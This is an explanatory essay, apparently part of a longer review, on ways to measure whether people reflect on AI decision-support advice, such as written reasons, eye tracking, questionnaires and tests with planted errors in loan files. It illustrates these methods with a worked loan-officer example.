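Such records are also easy to overinterpret. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most people in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem. One of the researchers took this as a sign of blind trust, but a person can send one message and then think hard about the reply. The first experiment also logged 11,944 messages for 4,920 problems, an average of 2.4, so some people must have sent many more than one.

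Written reasons show researchers more directly what a person thought. An officer who writes "income fell because of an operation, now recovered" has clearly looked beyond the system's figures. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026) describes how a language model can assess such material at scale by sorting students' conversations with an AI into levels from passive to interactive, based mainly on what the students wrote. This method will underrate people who think without typing. People may also write reasons after the decision to justify something they did without thinking, and a busy officer can have a language model write them. Requiring reasons may itself make people think, so a study that requires them from everyone may not show how people normally decide.

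A short surprise test might avoid some of these problems. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a paper on software engineers who work with AI coding agents, uses Bloom's levels of thinking to separate remembering what happened from understanding, analysing and evaluating it. After a decision, researchers could ask the officer what the income figure was and which year it came from. An officer who can't answer probably didn't examine the figure, although one who can may never have asked whether it was still accurate. The test would work only once or twice before officers began to prepare for it.

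Thinking aloud reveals more about how a decision develops. Drosos and colleagues asked participants to talk while they worked and counted 12 kinds of remark and action in the recordings. People who saw critiques made more remarks of almost every kind, but the differences were not significant, and the number of actions was nearly the same (155 against 152). Such counts give a passing comment the same weight as a doubt that changes the decision. Thinking aloud also takes hours to analyse for each person, may itself make people more careful, and is hard to use with a patient in the room.

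### Eyes, pupils and brain activity

An eye tracker can show whether the officer looked at the income figure, which is useful if the officer claims to have checked it. It can't show whether they wondered if the figure was out of date. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light and emotion. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp sensors, can also show signs of engagement. Fischer and Schraffenberger consider EEG and pupil measurement too laborious for routine use, which is partly why they argue for a questionnaire.

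The main problem, which cheaper equipment would not solve, is that a measure of effort can't show whether someone is working hard to test the advice, to think of reasons in its favour, or to understand a confusing screen. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on people who oversee AI agents, recommends interpreting several signals together and in context, and warns that visible activity doesn't mean that someone is evaluating the output.

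Combining measures helps most when they have different weaknesses. An officer who looked at the income, opened the bank statements and wrote a reason that mentions the operation very likely thought about the case. Pupil size, EEG and decision time together would be less convincing, because all three might reflect the same confusion.

### Measuring the person instead of the decision

*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues, 2026) uses made-up situations to assess how reflective a person is in general. The researchers asked 473 adults to write what they would do in two situations, and why. In one, a doctor has prescribed a standard medicine but a popular health influencer warns against it. In the other, the participant has paid a deposit for a birthday dinner, and a friend forwards alarming customer reviews that contradict the professional critics. Participants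 took a median of 11.8 minutes, and a language model assessed their answers using fixed rules.

The researchers compared the answers with scores on four questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. People who solved more of them were more likely to give four of the five kinds of response that the researchers had predicted. These included a plan to consult good sources about the medicine and, surprisingly for a sign of reflection, an angry rebuke of the friend.

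The test is poorly suited to overreliance because it gives credit for trusting doctors and critics over influencers and customers. Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust experts out of habit, without evaluating the evidence. A hospital's DSS looks like an official source, so someone who accepts whatever it recommends might do well on the test. In the medicine scenario, 45% of people chose to wait and investigate, but the main measure for that decision counted only acceptance. Waiting to investigate seems at least as thoughtful as taking the medicine.

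Counting words may be a misleading way to measure reflection. In the test, people who did better on the trick questions used fewer words such as "should" and "could" and fewer contrasting words, which researchers often treat as signs of complex thinking. The better performers may have been surer of their reasons.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) presents a 13-item questionnaire that also measures a general tendency. It covers how people verify AI output, learn about AI and reflect on its effects. Unlike the other questionnaires, it has gone through all three phases of development, with 1,341 participants in six studies. Scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with a measure of the desire to make a good impression. This is reassuring, but that measure covers claims such as always being a good listener, so it can't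 show whether people adjust their answers to what they think the researchers in a particular study hope to find.

In the last study, 191 people judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false. Those with higher questionnaire scores were more accurate, but the scores explained only 6% of the differences in accuracy. The scores also predicted how deeply people said they had reflected in a writing task (9% of the differences) better than they predicted a language model's assessment of what those people wrote (3%).

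A hospital could use either measure to find out whether reflective questions help some kinds of people more than others, but neither can show whether a doctor thought about a particular patient.

### Checking a measure against planted errors

Lau and colleagues' test with false statements is a good model for validating measures of a single decision. Researchers could plant errors in loan files, record how officers handle each file, and see whether the measure separates officers who find the errors from those who miss them.

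Suppose 100 officers each receive a file with an out-of-date income, and the bank statements show the current one. Sixty officers open the statements, and 33 of those officers find the error. Of the 40 who don't, two find it another way.

| | Found the error | Missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the statements | 33 | 27 |
| Did not open them | 2 | 38 |

A common way to summarize how well a measure separates successes from failures is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher on it than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A useless measure gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Opening the statements gets about 76% here. For comparison, when people used ChatGPT in Fernandes and colleagues' second study, their confidence ratings got only 62% at separating their own right answers from their wrong ones. Few researchers should accept a self-report scale that does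 no better than that as a substitute for counting errors.

Even a high figure could mislead, because finding an error also changes behaviour. An officer who notices the old income will open more documents, take longer and write more, so these behaviours may result from the discovery rather than lead to it. Researchers could count only what the officer did before first mentioning the problem. They could also test whether officers who score highly on files without errors find more errors in other files.

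Knowledge also complicates matters, since experienced officers may both open the right documents and know what to look for. Comparing each officer's successes with their own failures would remove some of the effect of these differences in knowledge. A stronger test would be to offer a randomly chosen half of the officers a bonus for finding errors. If the bonus led them to check more and find more, a good measure of thinking should rise too, but it should not rise merely because the software is slow.

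The errors used to validate a measure must also vary, because a measure validated on one kind of error may only show whether people looked in one particular place. For example, opening the bank statements is a good sign of thought when the income is wrong, but it is irrelevant when the system has confused two applicants with the same name.

Fischer and Schraffenberger suggest that their questionnaire could also serve as a checklist to remind people to consider alternatives. If so, filling it in after every file would make officers more reflective, even those in the group meant to work without help. Researchers could avoid this by giving the questionnaire only once, after the last file.

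### If people think harder and still accept wrong advice

Ghosh and colleagues found that people who answered what-if questions about an AI's plan tended to pick steps that were central to the task. The researchers took this as evidence of deliberate engagement. Yet overreliance was highest in this group, perhaps because the error was often in a step they had not picked.

If engagement rose in a trial and overreliance did not fall, the first suspicion should be that the measure had recorded effort, or the wish to appear thoughtful, instead of scrutiny of the advice. A measure that had already passed the test with planted errors would make this less likely. The explanation would then have to lie between the thinking and the decision, and the records could help to find it:

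- Officers who thought hard but never opened the bank statements needed a question that pointed them there.
- Officers who read the statements and didn't see the conflict probably lacked the knowledge to recognise it.
- Officers who noted the conflict and refused the loan anyway may have feared blame for overruling the system, which is a matter for their managers.

People may also have used the extra thought to find better arguments for the wrong advice. Their written reasons would then be longer and more confident, which would count as a success on most process measures.

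Reflective questions might still be worth asking when the person affected is owed reasons for the decision, but a hospital or bank shouldn't present them as a safeguard against wrong advice. It also shouldn't use a high engagement score as proof of effective human oversight, although Fischer and Schraffenberger hope their scale could serve as an indirect measure of that oversight.

Conversely, officers might accept wrong advice less often without showing any sign of deeper thought, because the question had merely alerted them to a problem with the income. The applicants would be no worse off, but a one-line warning might then work just as well.
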